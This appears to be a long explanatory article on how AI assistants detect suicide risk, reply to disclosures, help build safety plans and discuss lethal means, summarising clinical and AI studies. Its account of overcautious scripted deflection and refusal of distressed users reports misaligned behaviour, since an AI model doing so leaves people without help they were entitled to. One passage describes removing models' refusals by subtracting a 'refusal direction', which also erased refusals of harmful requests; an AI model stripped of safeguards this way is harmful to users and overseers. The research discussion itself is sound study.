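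*Self-harm* (2022), a clinical guideline for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises professionals not to use risk tools or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also advises against using them to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Assessment should focus instead on what the person needs and how to support their safety.

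NHS England reports that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings may still contain some information, since most deaths would occur in the low-risk group if services rated nearly all their patients that way. Even so, the figure is a strong reason not to withhold help because of a low rating.

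Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, think this criticism has gone too far. They argue that a model should give a probability instead of a label, and that critics give too much weight to the share of flags that prove correct. They also think the right threshold for acting depends on the clinical context. They have a point about thresholds, since a signal too weak to justify a hospital admission may be strong enough to justify a phone call. But that doesn't justify the practice NICE objects to, in which a low score is used to deny someone care.

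### One million users and a very good detector

The same arithmetic applies to an assistant's risk classifier, even though the classifier only has to recognize what someone is expressing now. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Among one million weekly users, that would be 1,500 people at risk in this sense and 998,500 others. This example assumes a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than the prediction algorithms above.

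- Of the 1,500 people at risk, it flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Of the 998,500 others, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985.
- It flags 11,335 people in all, of whom 1,350, or about 12%, are at risk.

Seven out of eight flags are false because people without the indicators outnumber people with them by more than 600 to one. At 800 million weekly users, the same detector would produce about nine million flags a week, eight million of them wrong. Raising specificity to 99.9% would make 57% of flags correct, but the detector would still miss 150 people with the indicators per million users. Some of the people flagged incorrectly would have passive suicidal thoughts, and they also deserve a kind reply.

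The example also assumes that the 1% error rate applies to a person's whole week. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, it would flag 63% of people who sent a hundred harmless messages. Long conversations give a detector more chances both to notice a crisis and to raise a false alarm, even if its accuracy doesn't decline as the conversation goes on.

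Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the assistant responds to a flag. About 7.4 people are wrongly flagged for each person at risk who is flagged, so acting on a flag makes sense if the benefit to that one person outweighs the harm to the 7.4 others. A gentle question easily meets that test, because a wrongly flagged novelist can answer that the scene is fiction and carry on after a moment's awkwardness.

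Alerting a relative, an employer or the police would do too much harm through false alarms. It would wrongly report nearly 10,000 of every million people as suicidal. Some would lose their privacy, and others could face a frightening visit from strangers. People who heard about this, including those in real danger, would have good reason to stop confiding in the assistant.

NHS England allows practitioners to share information without consent when there is an immediate risk to life, but asks them to discuss this with the person first if possible and to consult colleagues about complex decisions. A practitioner making this decision has normally spoken with the person, while a classifier has only matched a pattern in text.

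Asking also gives the assistant better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the flagged people who are at risk say yes when asked, as do 2% of those who are not at risk. That would give 810 correct yeses and about 200 mistaken ones, so about four in five people who say yes would be at risk. The other 540 people at risk would say no, so the assistant should keep watching for signs of risk after a no.

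### What assistants do after a disclosure

Recognizing risk is of little use if the next reply is poor. Two recent studies examined the replies themselves.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Forty-three US clinicians and trainees played fictional clients. In each conversation they made seven disclosures, one at a time, including hopelessness, a past psychiatric hospital stay and a previous suicide attempt. They worded each disclosure themselves, then checked the model's reply for five things, such as empathy and an invitation to keep talking. This produced 829 rated replies.

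The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but it named a specific resource only 41% of the time and invited the person to keep talking only 14% of the time. Invitations became rarer as disclosures accumulated. For a disclosure of past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% at the seventh exchange. Over the same exchanges, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly.

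Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and consider it a hazard, because someone who has just confided in an assistant may take it as rejection. They couldn't tell whether the length of the conversation or the growing list of disclosures caused the change, since both increased together. Another limitation is that the same participant usually wrote the message and rated the reply. The model also had modest capabilities even when they tested it in July 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading assistants, though it is still worth checking them for the same pattern.

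In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied what would make replies safer. They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts, most expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, from three datasets. Each model answered every post under four conditions: with no extra information, with a label describing the signs of risk, with a response protocol written with clinicians, and with both the label and the protocol. A separate model checked each reply for 29 possible problems, including inattention, stigma, false information and agreement with harmful beliefs.

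The table shows the percentage of replies with at least one problem for four of the models, on posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

| Model | Post alone | Label | Protocol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

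On these posts, the label significantly increased problems in four of the eight models and significantly reduced them in none. Some models did engage more when given the label. Llama's refusals, including replies that only deflected or stayed generic, fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But the extra engagement brought new mistakes. With Gemma-3-27B on posts from X, inattention fell from 11.9% to 6.2% of replies, but inaccurate information, which included irrelevant resources and unwarranted advice to escalate, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Labels helped some models on the other two datasets, so their effect was inconsistent.

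Goel and colleagues also tried to stop two of the models from refusing by altering their internal representations of text, which are long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over ordinary harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". None of these requests were related to suicide. Then, while each model replied to a set of posts weighted towards those it had previously refused, they subtracted the part of its internal numbers that lay along this direction.

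On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, but the share of its replies with at least one problem rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. Phi-4-mini's share rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Both models also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm. Across the two models and three datasets, problems increased in five of six comparisons and stayed level in the other. Another reason not to treat this change as a remedy is that it cut Llama's refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 87% to 2%, and an assistant has to keep refusing requests for information that could help someone harm themselves.

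The protocol worked much better. Used alone, it significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Used with the label, it significantly reduced them in all 24, leaving problems in 1.9% to 6.6% of replies. The protocol sets out what to do at three levels of concern. At the highest, the assistant states its concern, acknowledges the person's distress, gives emergency and crisis-line options, encourages contact with a trusted person, and ends by asking whether the person is safe right now. At the middle level, the assistant asks directly about thoughts of ending their life. At the lowest, when nothing suggests suicide, it helps with what the person wrote about.

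The gains are large, but part of them may come from how the test was designed. The crisis reply is limited to about 150 words and leaves out coping exercises and general advice, so it has less room for mistakes. A language model scored the replies, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score doesn't establish that anyone would feel supported or seek help. Each model also wrote only one reply per post, so the study did not test how the crisis message reads when an assistant repeats it.

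### The dispute over overreaction

Developers who favor a firm, standard crisis message argue that missing a signal can be fatal, while giving someone a phone number they don't need does little harm. Models in the Transluce simulations did fail to react, helping with suicide-related writing tasks despite signs of distress. A fixed message is also predictable, so it won't include an invented hotline or affirm that the person is a burden. When someone's suicidal intent is high, a short instruction may also be easier to take in than a thoughtful paragraph.

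Critics reply that scripted crisis messages can do harm. Someone who has finally said they want to die and receives a scripted message may feel rejected even by software. Judd and colleagues cite stigma research that links such experiences to distrust and less willingness to seek help. People may also learn which words trigger the script and avoid them, so overreaction would cause some of the missed signals it was meant to prevent. These harms are plausible, but neither of the two studies measured how people in a crisis respond to a scripted message.

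A standard procedure can still miss suicide risk. A parent quoted by NHS England describes their son's risk assessment as "three crude questions from a checklist". The assessment rated him as low risk the day before he died by suicide.

Continued conversation with an AI assistant is a problem if it replaces human contact. When a therapist invites a client to say more, the client is already talking to someone who can arrange care. Judd and colleagues counted such invitations as good practice because clinicians do, but that judgment applies to AI assistants only if the conversation leads the user towards other people.

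Much of the disagreement comes from treating the crisis number and the conversation as alternatives. Goel and colleagues counted a referral as a refusal only when it replaced a real answer, which seems the right standard. If the person's first remark is ambiguous, an assistant can respond to what they said and ask one direct question. If they then state an intent to act, most of the reply should focus on getting them human help, with a sentence or two specific to them. After that, the number can stay on screen in a banner so that the assistant doesn't have to repeat the same paragraph each time the person mentions wanting to die.

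## Making a safety plan in conversation

Someone who is thinking about suicide but doesn't mean to act on it tonight can use the calmer hours to make a safety plan for the next time their intent rises. The plan has to exist beforehand because in a crisis "we are panicked and not great at generating solutions," according to the psychologist Barbara Stanley, quoted by Crisis Now, a website about crisis care. An assistant can easily ask the questions that go into a plan, but it is harder to get answers that a frightened person could use at two in the morning.

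### The six steps

Stanley and her colleague Gregory Brown developed the Safety Planning Intervention, the best-known form of safety plan. *Safety Planning Intervention* (Stanley and Brown, 2012) describes the usual emergency care for suicidal patients as assessing their risk and referring them elsewhere. The plan gives patients something to use until they are seen there.

Safer Society's *SPI Review Guide* (2025) puts a risk assessment before the form, with time for the person to describe what led up to the crisis and what happened at its peak and afterwards. The clinician listens for warning signs and for anything that helped, and much of the plan therefore comes from the person's own story. The two then fill in the form's six steps together, which takes 20 minutes or more according to *The Safety Plan Intervention*, training slides from the Center for the Prevention of Suicide.

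The answers in this table are invented.

| Step | A plain way to ask | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | How do you know a crisis is starting? | "Sad" | "I think I can't take any more, and I stop answering messages" |
| 2. Coping alone | What takes your mind off it without anyone else? | "Distract myself" | "Walk the dog to the canal with the radio on" |
| 3. People and places for distraction | Who is good company, or where could you go? | "Go out" | "The snooker hall, open till midnight" |
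| 4. People to ask for help | Who could you tell that you're in a crisis? | "Call a friend" | A named person, a way to reach them and something to say |
| 5. Professionals and services | Who could you contact for professional help? | "My doctor" | The doctor's name and number, a crisis line, the nearest emergency department |
| 6. Safer surroundings | What could we make safer, and who could help? | "Be careful" | "My brother is coming on Saturday morning to help with this" |

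Steps 3 and 4 look similar because both list people, but those in step 3 only have to be good company, and the person need not mention suicide to them. Step 4 lists those the person would tell about their suicidal thoughts.

The steps are ordered from what someone can do immediately and alone to what takes more effort and disclosure. Someone can go for a walk even when everyone else is asleep. Telling a friend takes courage, and calling a crisis line may take more. If the walk is enough, the person also learns that they can get through a bad hour. The sixth step is no less important, but it comes last because people may find it easier to discuss once they have other ways to cope.

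However, people don't have to work through the steps in order. A person in immediate danger should go straight to emergency help, and an assistant should write that at the top of the plan. Otherwise, someone might keep trying earlier steps, such as the walk and the snooker hall, while their intent is rising. The Safety Plan Template (2025) from 9-8-8: Suicide Crisis Helpline, Canada's national crisis line, prints the helpline's number under step 5, so even a half-finished copy includes a number to call.

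### Crisis response plans and no-suicide contracts

A crisis response plan closely resembles a safety plan and fits on an index card. It covers warning signs, things the person can do alone, people to turn to and professional help. The standard version does not include counseling on limiting access to lethal means. Some versions add the person's reasons for living.

Both kinds of plan replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promised a clinician not to attempt suicide. The contract included no steps for the patient to take instead. The review *Safety Planning* reports no evidence that such contracts reduce suicidal behavior. They may also do harm, because patients who fear disappointing the clinician may hide their suicidal thoughts.

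A language model could easily produce a kind-sounding, informal version of this contract, such as "Promise me you'll still be here tomorrow." Someone who has made that promise may find it harder to write again when things get worse, which is when another message matters most.

### What the trials found

*Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches among 97 US soldiers who came for an emergency mental health appointment at Fort Carson, Colorado. Every soldier received a risk assessment, supportive listening, crisis numbers and a referral. As the contract for safety, therapists then asked a randomly chosen third whether they could keep themselves safe if they went home that day. The others wrote a crisis response plan on a card with the therapist's help, and half of these also talked about their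 reasons for living.

Over six months, three of the 65 soldiers with a plan attempted suicide, one of whom died, compared with five of the 32 in the contract group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of attempts in the two groups, was 0.24 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.96). Adjusted for the severity of the soldiers' suicidal thoughts at the start, the ratio was 0.29 (0.06 to 1.18) and no longer statistically significant.

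A difference of one or two suicide attempts would have changed that result. The researchers had hoped to recruit 360 soldiers, but a review board halted enrollment for a year after staff changes. Two of the investigators earn money from training people in crisis response plans. In their guideline, the US departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense recommended crisis response planning based on this one trial, and they had low confidence in the evidence, according to the Psychological Health Center of Excellence's *Crisis Response Planning for Suicidality* (2021).

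In 2018, Stanley and colleagues published a much larger study of the six-step plan. Five Veterans Affairs emergency departments gave 1,186 patients a safety plan and at least two follow-up calls, while four others gave 454 patients usual care. According to medical records, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second had suicidal behavior within six months (odds ratio 0.56, 0.33 to 0.95), or one fewer person for every 44 who received the plan and calls. The first group also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

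*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this a randomized trial, but it was a cohort comparison. The departments that offered the plan may have differed from the others in ways that also affected patients' risk.

The same article cites a 2021 meta-analysis of six studies with 3,536 participants, including the soldiers' trial and the Veterans Affairs study. The pooled relative risk for suicidal behavior in adults was 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80). About 7% of people in the planning groups and 14% in the comparison groups showed suicidal behavior. Adjusting for small unpublished studies raised the relative risk to 0.71, still a clear benefit, but four of the six studies had a high risk of bias. The meta-analysis found no clear effect on suicidal ideation.

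The results are less encouraging for young people. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found ten studies of safety planning as a standalone treatment, with 1,002 adolescents, and could pool five of them. They report no significant association between safety planning and suicidal ideation, suicidal behavior, attempts or return visits to hospital. Their interval for ideation, 0.01 to 0.21, excludes zero, which seems inconsistent with calling that result non-significant, but the difference is tiny either way.

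### Why the results differ

Most of the adult studies tested a safety plan combined with other support. Of the six in the meta-analysis, three added phone calls, letters or therapy sessions, and two took place in case management services, where staff keep in touch with patients. The sixth, the soldiers' trial, comes closest to testing a plan alone. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, describes stronger effects when planning is part of a wider program of care.

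A plan could also change what people do without changing how often they think about suicide. Its purpose is to get someone through a bad hour, and suicidal thoughts may return the following week. The meta-analysis found no clear effect on ideation, but it had too little data to rule one out. Only three studies with 283 people measured ideation, and their average favored planning by 0.69 standard deviations, with an interval from just below zero to 1.42. In the soldiers' trial, ideation fell faster with a plan, although the standard plan showed no advantage at three months.

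The studies of young people are too small to show whether safety planning helps or harms them. Albaum and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.03 for suicide attempts, with an interval from 0.12 to 8.88, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. Most of the studies were US pilots, according to *Study investigates efficacy of safety planning interventions for suicide prevention among children*, from SickKids, the Toronto hospital that led the review. Hannah Harp, commenting on the review for clinicians, adds that nobody recorded what other care the young people received before follow-up, which could obscure any difference between the groups.

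Planning may also work differently for a child, who can't always choose whom to call or what happens at home. Ewell Foster, Smith and colleagues note in *Collaborative Safety Planning with Youth during a Suicide-Related Emergency* (2024) that clinicians have little formal guidance on adapting the method to young people and their families. Harp describes seeing plans signed by an eight-year-old or written in a language the parents couldn't read. Still, in one trial, a family crisis intervention that included planning raised the share of young patients who received follow-up care from 76% to 92%.

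Adding calls to a safety plan doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *SAFETEL* (O'Connor, Smillie and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 120 people in Scottish hospitals after a suicide attempt to usual care alone or usual care with a safety plan and up to five calls. People given the plan and calls returned to hospital for a further attempt at 1.10 times the rate of those given usual care alone (confidence interval 0.43 to 2.79). The trial was designed to test whether a larger one was practical, so it provides little evidence about whether the plan and calls help.

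Safety planning followed by human contact probably prevents some suicidal behavior in adults. The evidence for a plan alone rests mainly on eight suicide attempts among 97 soldiers. If an assistant helps someone write a plan and never hears from them again, its help is closer to a plan alone.

### How specific real plans are

Clinicians often accept vague entries too. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* (Donnelly, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studied 266 plans from 61 clinics in New York State. Trained coders had scored each entry as 0 (nothing useful written), 1 (vague or irrelevant), 2 (somewhat specific) or 3 (highly specific). Among warning signs, "moody" scores 1, "not sleeping well" scores 2 and "feeling trapped and stuck" scores 3.

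The coders gave the top score to 39% of warning signs. Of the things people could do alone, only 20% got the top score and 45% were vague. Entries on making the surroundings safer were worst, with 10% highly specific and 29% scoring 0.

Donnelly and colleagues then had three language models score the same entries. They measured agreement with the coders by a weighted F1-score, which penalizes both missed cases and false positives and runs from 0 to 100. On the four-level scale, the best model's average ranged from 52 for warning signs to 79 for reasons for living. Merging two of the levels raised the best scores to between 77 and 92, partly because fewer levels give a model fewer ways to be wrong.

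For an assistant that has to decide whether to ask again, the errors matter more than the averages. With the two specific levels merged, the best model for warning signs recognized 88% of the vague entries. It also marked 23% of the specific ones as vague, and because specific entries were far more common, fewer than half of the entries it called vague were vague. An assistant with this error rate would keep pressing people who had already given a good answer, and some would get fed up and stop.

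The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and o3-mini, all much less capable than those available in late 2026, so current assistants may judge entries better. Better models would not fix the study's two other limits. The researchers had to drop steps 3 to 5 because removing names and phone numbers for privacy left too many blanks, so the study has no scores for entries such as "call a friend". The coders and models also saw only the finished text, so a plan invented entirely by software could get the highest scores.

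### From "call a friend" to a usable entry

Suppose Ruth had a bad Friday night and is talking to an assistant on Sunday afternoon. The assistant has asked her directly about suicide, and she has no intent to act today. Under step 4 of the safety plan, she types "call a friend".

The assistant asks who she would be most likely to call. She names Colin, from work, and it asks whether he knows about the suicidal thoughts. She says he doesn't and that he thinks she has been tired. For now, Colin belongs in step 3, as someone to watch the football with, and step 4 is still empty.

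The assistant asks Ruth whether she would want to tell Colin or whether someone else would be easier. Ruth thinks he would be fine about it, but she would never ring him at midnight because she wouldn't know how to start. The assistant asks what she could send him that needed no explaining, and she settles on a short text. Colin may be asleep, so the assistant asks who else there is. Ruth names her sister Bev, who already knows and keeps her phone on.

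The assistant then asks how likely she is to send that text on a night like Friday, a check that also appears in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Safety Plan Quick Guide*. "Maybe half," she writes. It would be easier if Colin already knew what the message meant, so she decides to tell him over lunch on Monday. Her entry now reads:

> Text Colin: "Bad night. Can you ring me?" If he hasn't rung in five minutes, call Bev. (Until I've talked to Colin, call Bev first.) If I think I might act on it, don't wait for either of them. Call or text 988, or call 911.

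Ruth supplied the names, the message and the obstacle in answer to the assistant's questions, and the assistant added the emergency instruction. The five minutes are deliberately short because many of the Innsbruck patients went quickly from thinking about suicide to attempting it.

The assistant has only Ruth's account of Colin and Bev, and a controlling partner can seem like a good person to list in a safety plan. It should therefore also ask whether contacting either of them has ever made things worse.

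That one line took about half a dozen questions. Asking that many for every line of the form would wear most people out, so it is probably better to finish one good entry in each step than to fill every blank. If Ruth gets tired, the assistant can stop once steps 4 and 5 are usable and leave the rest for another day.

### Whether a person or a program ran the chat

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) announced that a "chat-based" form of crisis response planning had helped teenagers with suicidal thoughts. A human wrote the replies, not a chatbot. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2023), describes a session of up to an hour in which a trained therapist and the teenager exchanged messages while the teenager typed the plan on a shared whiteboard.

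In *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, Gorka, Fuller and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 51 adolescents to planning by chat, planning in person, or a control session. The control session also involved a therapist, who assessed the teenager's risk before the teenager completed a safety plan worksheet alone.

Two weeks later, about 40% of the participants no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. Scores for the severity of suicidal thoughts fell in the chat and control groups but not in the in-person group. With about 17 people in each group, these differences are weak evidence. The teenagers rated the chat as more appropriate than the control session, and the medical center says those in the chat group were more likely to use their plan than those who had met a therapist in person. These results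 support typing as a way to make a plan with a therapist, but they don't show that the therapist is unnecessary.

Software delivers some other interventions. One registered trial for people aged 18 to 24, also listed by Syfrah, includes four weeks of automated text messages that lead people through the planning steps. These messages are the comparison condition, so the investigators evidently don't regard them as the main treatment. *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth* (Bryan, 2026) tested an app for young people at high risk, but the trial had no comparison group, so any improvement might have come without the app.

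A pilot trial in Ireland has a stronger design. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* describes a randomized comparison, but the participants already receive care from clinicians at community mental health services. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits Following an Initial Suicide Attempt*, a 2025 quasi-experimental study, looks at what happens after patients activate a digital plan. Such results are hard to interpret because people who activate a plan may be more motivated or less unwell than people who don't.

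Rainbow, Russell and Melia (2025), in *Safety planning interventions to address suicidality in adults*, reviewed 20 studies, four of them conducted online. They judged safety planning favorably overall, though the studies differed widely in the interventions they delivered and the outcomes they measured. None of the software described here was a general-purpose assistant building a plan in open conversation.

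### Where an assistant can go wrong

An assistant can easily make the mistake of writing the safety plan for the person. A language model can fill in all six steps in seconds with walks, warm baths and breathing exercises. The result looks complete, and a tired person may well accept it. But the soldiers wrote their own cards, and *Use of crisis management interventions among suicidal patients* found that recalling parts of the plan was associated with a larger drop in suicidal ideation. People who were already improving may simply have remembered more, but it still seems unlikely that someone in a crisis will remember a list they only skimmed.

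If a person can't think of anything, the assistant can reasonably suggest two or three things, ask which of them the person has done before, and leave the rest out of the plan.

A lonely person may also name the assistant under step 4 as their main source of support, because it is always available and never seems tired. One SAFETEL participant found planning very difficult because they had few friends they could rely on at the time. Software can't come round, wait in an emergency department or notice next week that the person has gone quiet, though it is arguably better than a blank line. The assistant could instead appear under step 2, as a way to pass an hour or read the plan back, and step 4 could hold a crisis line until there is a person to put there. Step 3 accepts places as well as people, so someone with no one to name can write down a library or a café.

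The most dangerous error is to make a safety plan when the person needs emergency help. If someone has already hurt themselves, or says they are about to, the assistant should give the emergency number and keep the conversation on getting help, because working through a form would waste time they may not have. The Veterans Affairs study included only patients whom clinicians had judged not to need hospitalization, so its results don't cover people in the most acute danger. The teenagers in the Ohio State study were having thoughts of killing themselves when they joined, but each had a therapist in the session.

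It would be equally wrong to refuse to make a safety plan with anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts, since those are the people the plan is for. Making a plan may also bring some relief. In *Effect of crisis response planning on patient mood and clinician decision making*, Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2018) found that soldiers' negative feelings eased more in sessions that included a plan. The assistant should still keep asking about suicidal intent, even if the person feels better right after making the plan.

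People can also lose a good plan, as some patients in SAFETEL's pilot phase did after leaving hospital. A plan made 200 turns earlier in a chat is about as hard to find as a lost one, and a later session may not include it. The person should leave the conversation with a copy on paper or in their phone's notes, and preferably give another to someone they trust. The copy has to be easy to change. Of the SAFETEL patients who made a plan, 59% said they used it at least once, and 47% revised it during the weeks of calls. They most often changed the things they could do alone and the people they could ask for help.

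### What the law allows

Laws on therapy and medical devices affect how a company may offer safety planning. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. It also bars those professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients on its own. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A blank template with instructions clearly fits that exemption. It is less clear whether a long conversation that assesses someone's risk and develops a personal plan does, especially if the company advertises it as treatment.

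Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends heavily on its intended use. Software that a company offers for treating or preventing a disease can count as a device and need review by the Food and Drug Administration. A company that claims its assistant reduces suicide attempts may therefore face legal scrutiny as well as requests for evidence. This law doesn't stop an assistant from giving someone in danger a crisis number, and a company's legal caution is a poor reason for the assistant to give only that number.

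### The transfer test for safety planning

People who turn to an AI assistant during a suicidal crisis only partly resemble the people in safety-planning studies. The best evidence comes from adults whom clinicians had already assessed, many of them soldiers or veterans. It is unknown whether safety planning helps teenagers.

The effect of safety planning may depend on having a human deliver it. SAFETEL participants stressed that the researchers who helped them were patient and seemed invested in their recovery. Nearly all the adult studies with favorable results also included further human contact. No trial has compared the same planning conversation with and without a human.

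An assistant seems well able to ask the safety plan's questions and help the user make vague answers more specific. Whether it leaves the answers to the user depends on its design, and developers can test this by checking how much of a finished plan came from the user. The assistant need not follow the method perfectly. SAFETEL's trained researchers averaged 84% on a rating of how fully they followed it.

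A wrong phone number under step 5 could do serious harm, so the assistant should take crisis numbers from a checked list rather than generate them from memory. If the assistant keeps working on the plan during an emergency, the person could die.

In SAFETEL, researchers tried to call each patient within 72 hours of discharge, asked about the plan and had a procedure for anyone at imminent risk. In a private chat, no one is responsible for noticing that a plan has failed and responding. Sharing the plan with a friend or clinician partly makes up for this, but only if the person at risk agrees and the friend or clinician understands what to do.

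Given these answers, an assistant can reasonably help an adult who is not in immediate danger draft a plan, as long as the plan is in the person's own words and someone else gets a copy where possible. With a teenager, it should try harder to involve a parent or another trusted adult, after asking whether that would be safe. The company should describe the plan as a draft to review with a clinician or crisis counselor, and shouldn't promise the reduction in suicidal behavior seen in the Veterans Affairs study.

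## Putting distance between the person and lethal means

In the safety plans that Donnelly and colleagues scored, the sixth step, making the surroundings safer, had the weakest entries. Yet this step requires the least from a person during a crisis. Someone may forget their coping strategies or decide not to ring a friend, but something removed from the house last week is still out of reach. Means counseling is a conversation that helps the person take this step.

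### Why a delay can save a life

Strong suicidal intent tends to fade within hours, and many of the Innsbruck patients went from decision to attempt within ten minutes. If the means are across town, a person's intent may pass before they can get to them. In an interview in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside says that people in this state don't realize they are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days, or even a few hours.

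Many people who lose access to one method of suicide do not switch to another, despite the common doubt that a determined person will find another way. Some do switch, but methods differ in how often they kill. In an invented example, 100 people would have attempted suicide with a method they can no longer reach, and 40 of them use another method while 60 make no attempt. Deaths fall if the alternative is less than two and a half times as deadly. If all 100 switch, deaths fall only if the alternative kills less often. The effect on deaths therefore depends partly on how many people switch, and the best evidence on that comes from whole populations.

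### What population-wide restriction achieves

Governments and site owners have put up barriers at particular places, banned some highly toxic products and limited how much medicine a customer can buy at once. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systematic reviews of such measures, which included 179 studies in 32 countries. One of the best-conducted reviews pooled 12 studies of sites with new restrictions and found that deaths there fell by about 91% (rate ratio 0.09, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). In the better studies of product bans, deaths involving the banned products fell by 28% to 61%, and overall suicide rates fell by 7% to 45%. The overall rates matter more because they include deaths among people who switched to another method.

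Some people do switch to another site or method. In one analysis, deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, although an 86% fall at the protected sites offset this. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that deaths by other methods rose in eight of 13 countries after suppliers made one household product less toxic. Across its 62 studies, however, the review found no equivalent shift to other methods.

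This evidence has weaknesses too. Steeg and colleagues gave 12 of the 20 reviews the lowest quality rating, the reviews of barriers repeatedly counted the same few sites, and most of the research comes from rich countries. Studies of firearm laws found small effects and had serious flaws. Even so, the evidence that restricting access to lethal means saves lives is stronger than the evidence for most other suicide prevention measures.

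The evidence on barriers doesn't automatically apply to means counseling, because counseling works only if the person, or someone close to them, acts on it at home. A barrier protects people whether or not they want it to, including those who have never told anyone they are suicidal.

### Whether counseling changes what people do at home

Counseling on Access to Lethal Means (CALM) trains clinicians to ask which lethal means a suicidal person could reach and to plan safer storage. Runyan, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality*, trained 16 clinicians at a children's hospital in Colorado. Over five months, the clinicians gave 209 families a five-minute session and offered them a free lock box. Researchers later reached 114 parents. Of the 110 families with medicines at home, 10 had locked them all up before the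 visit and 84 had by follow-up. All 33 families with guns said the guns were now locked, up from 22.

The project had no comparison group. Parents whose child has just been in hospital for suicidal thoughts may well lock up lethal means without any advice, and may also tell a caller from the hospital that they have done so when they haven't.

A larger trial suggests that both doubts are reasonable. In *Changes in Firearm and Medication Storage Practices in Homes of Youths* (Miller, Salhi and colleagues, 2020), four hospitals adopted counseling one after another, and 575 caregivers described their storage two weeks after a child's visit. The odds of improving medicine storage were three times as high once a hospital had adopted counseling, and twice as high after the researchers adjusted for changes over time. For firearm storage, the same adjustment lowered the odds ratio from 2.1 to 0.7,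 so there was no longer an apparent benefit. Only 208 of the caregivers owned firearms, too few to establish whether counseling improves firearm storage.

Adults who are at risk themselves are harder to help. In *Counseling on Access to Lethal Means-Emergency Department (CALM-ED)* (Mueller, Naganathan and Griffey, 2020), nurses and other non-physician staff counseled 166 adults who were going home after a suicidal crisis. Of the 84 who reported access to lethal means, 63 could describe a specific storage plan before they left. Staff reached 51 of the 166 by phone two or three days later. Ten said they had no access to lethal means, 17 had stored them safely and 24 had not. So more than half of those who needed to act had not done so, and people who didn't answer the phone may have done worse.

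The best evidence on firearms comes from Project Safe Guard, a randomized trial among 232 members of the Mississippi National Guard. *Lethal Means Counseling, Distribution of Cable Locks, and Safe Firearm Storage Practices* (2021) tested counseling and free locks, separately and together. According to the New Jersey Gun Violence Research Center, people who had a single counseling session were more likely to start using locks and gun safes, and the difference lasted six months.

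Locking up guns at home may do little to protect adults who can unlock them. *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide* (Miller, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 725 suicides from 1993 in US households with guns. If locking guns prevented firearm suicides, locked guns should have been less common in the homes of people who died by firearm than in the homes of people who died by other means. Among adults, they were not (odds ratio 1.15, interval 0.67 to 1.95). Among people aged 15 to 20, they were, but that finding rests on 50 deaths. The interval for adults still leaves room for a moderate benefit, and the data are more than thirty years old.

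This makes storage away from home more important. In *The Impact of Lethal Means Counseling on Openness to Out‐of‐Home Firearm Storage*, Anestis, Paruk and colleagues (2026) used the Project Safe Guard data to see whether the 15-minute session made people more willing to let someone they trust keep their gun during a period of distress. Among those who had been completely unwilling, 13 of 23 became at least somewhat open to it right after the session, compared with 5 of 24 in the control group. By six months the figures were 11 of 18 and 9 of 22, a difference that could easily be chance. People who say they are willing also may not hand over their gun.

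### Whether counseling prevents attempts

All these studies measured storage or willingness to change it. The evidence on suicide attempts is much more limited. *A Quasi-Experimental Analysis of Lethal Means Assessment* (Boggs, Beck and colleagues, 2020) estimated that when clinicians assessed a patient's access to lethal means, the risk of a suicide attempt or death within 180 days fell from 3.3% to 0.83%. That would mean one fewer person attempting suicide or dying for about every 40 patients assessed.

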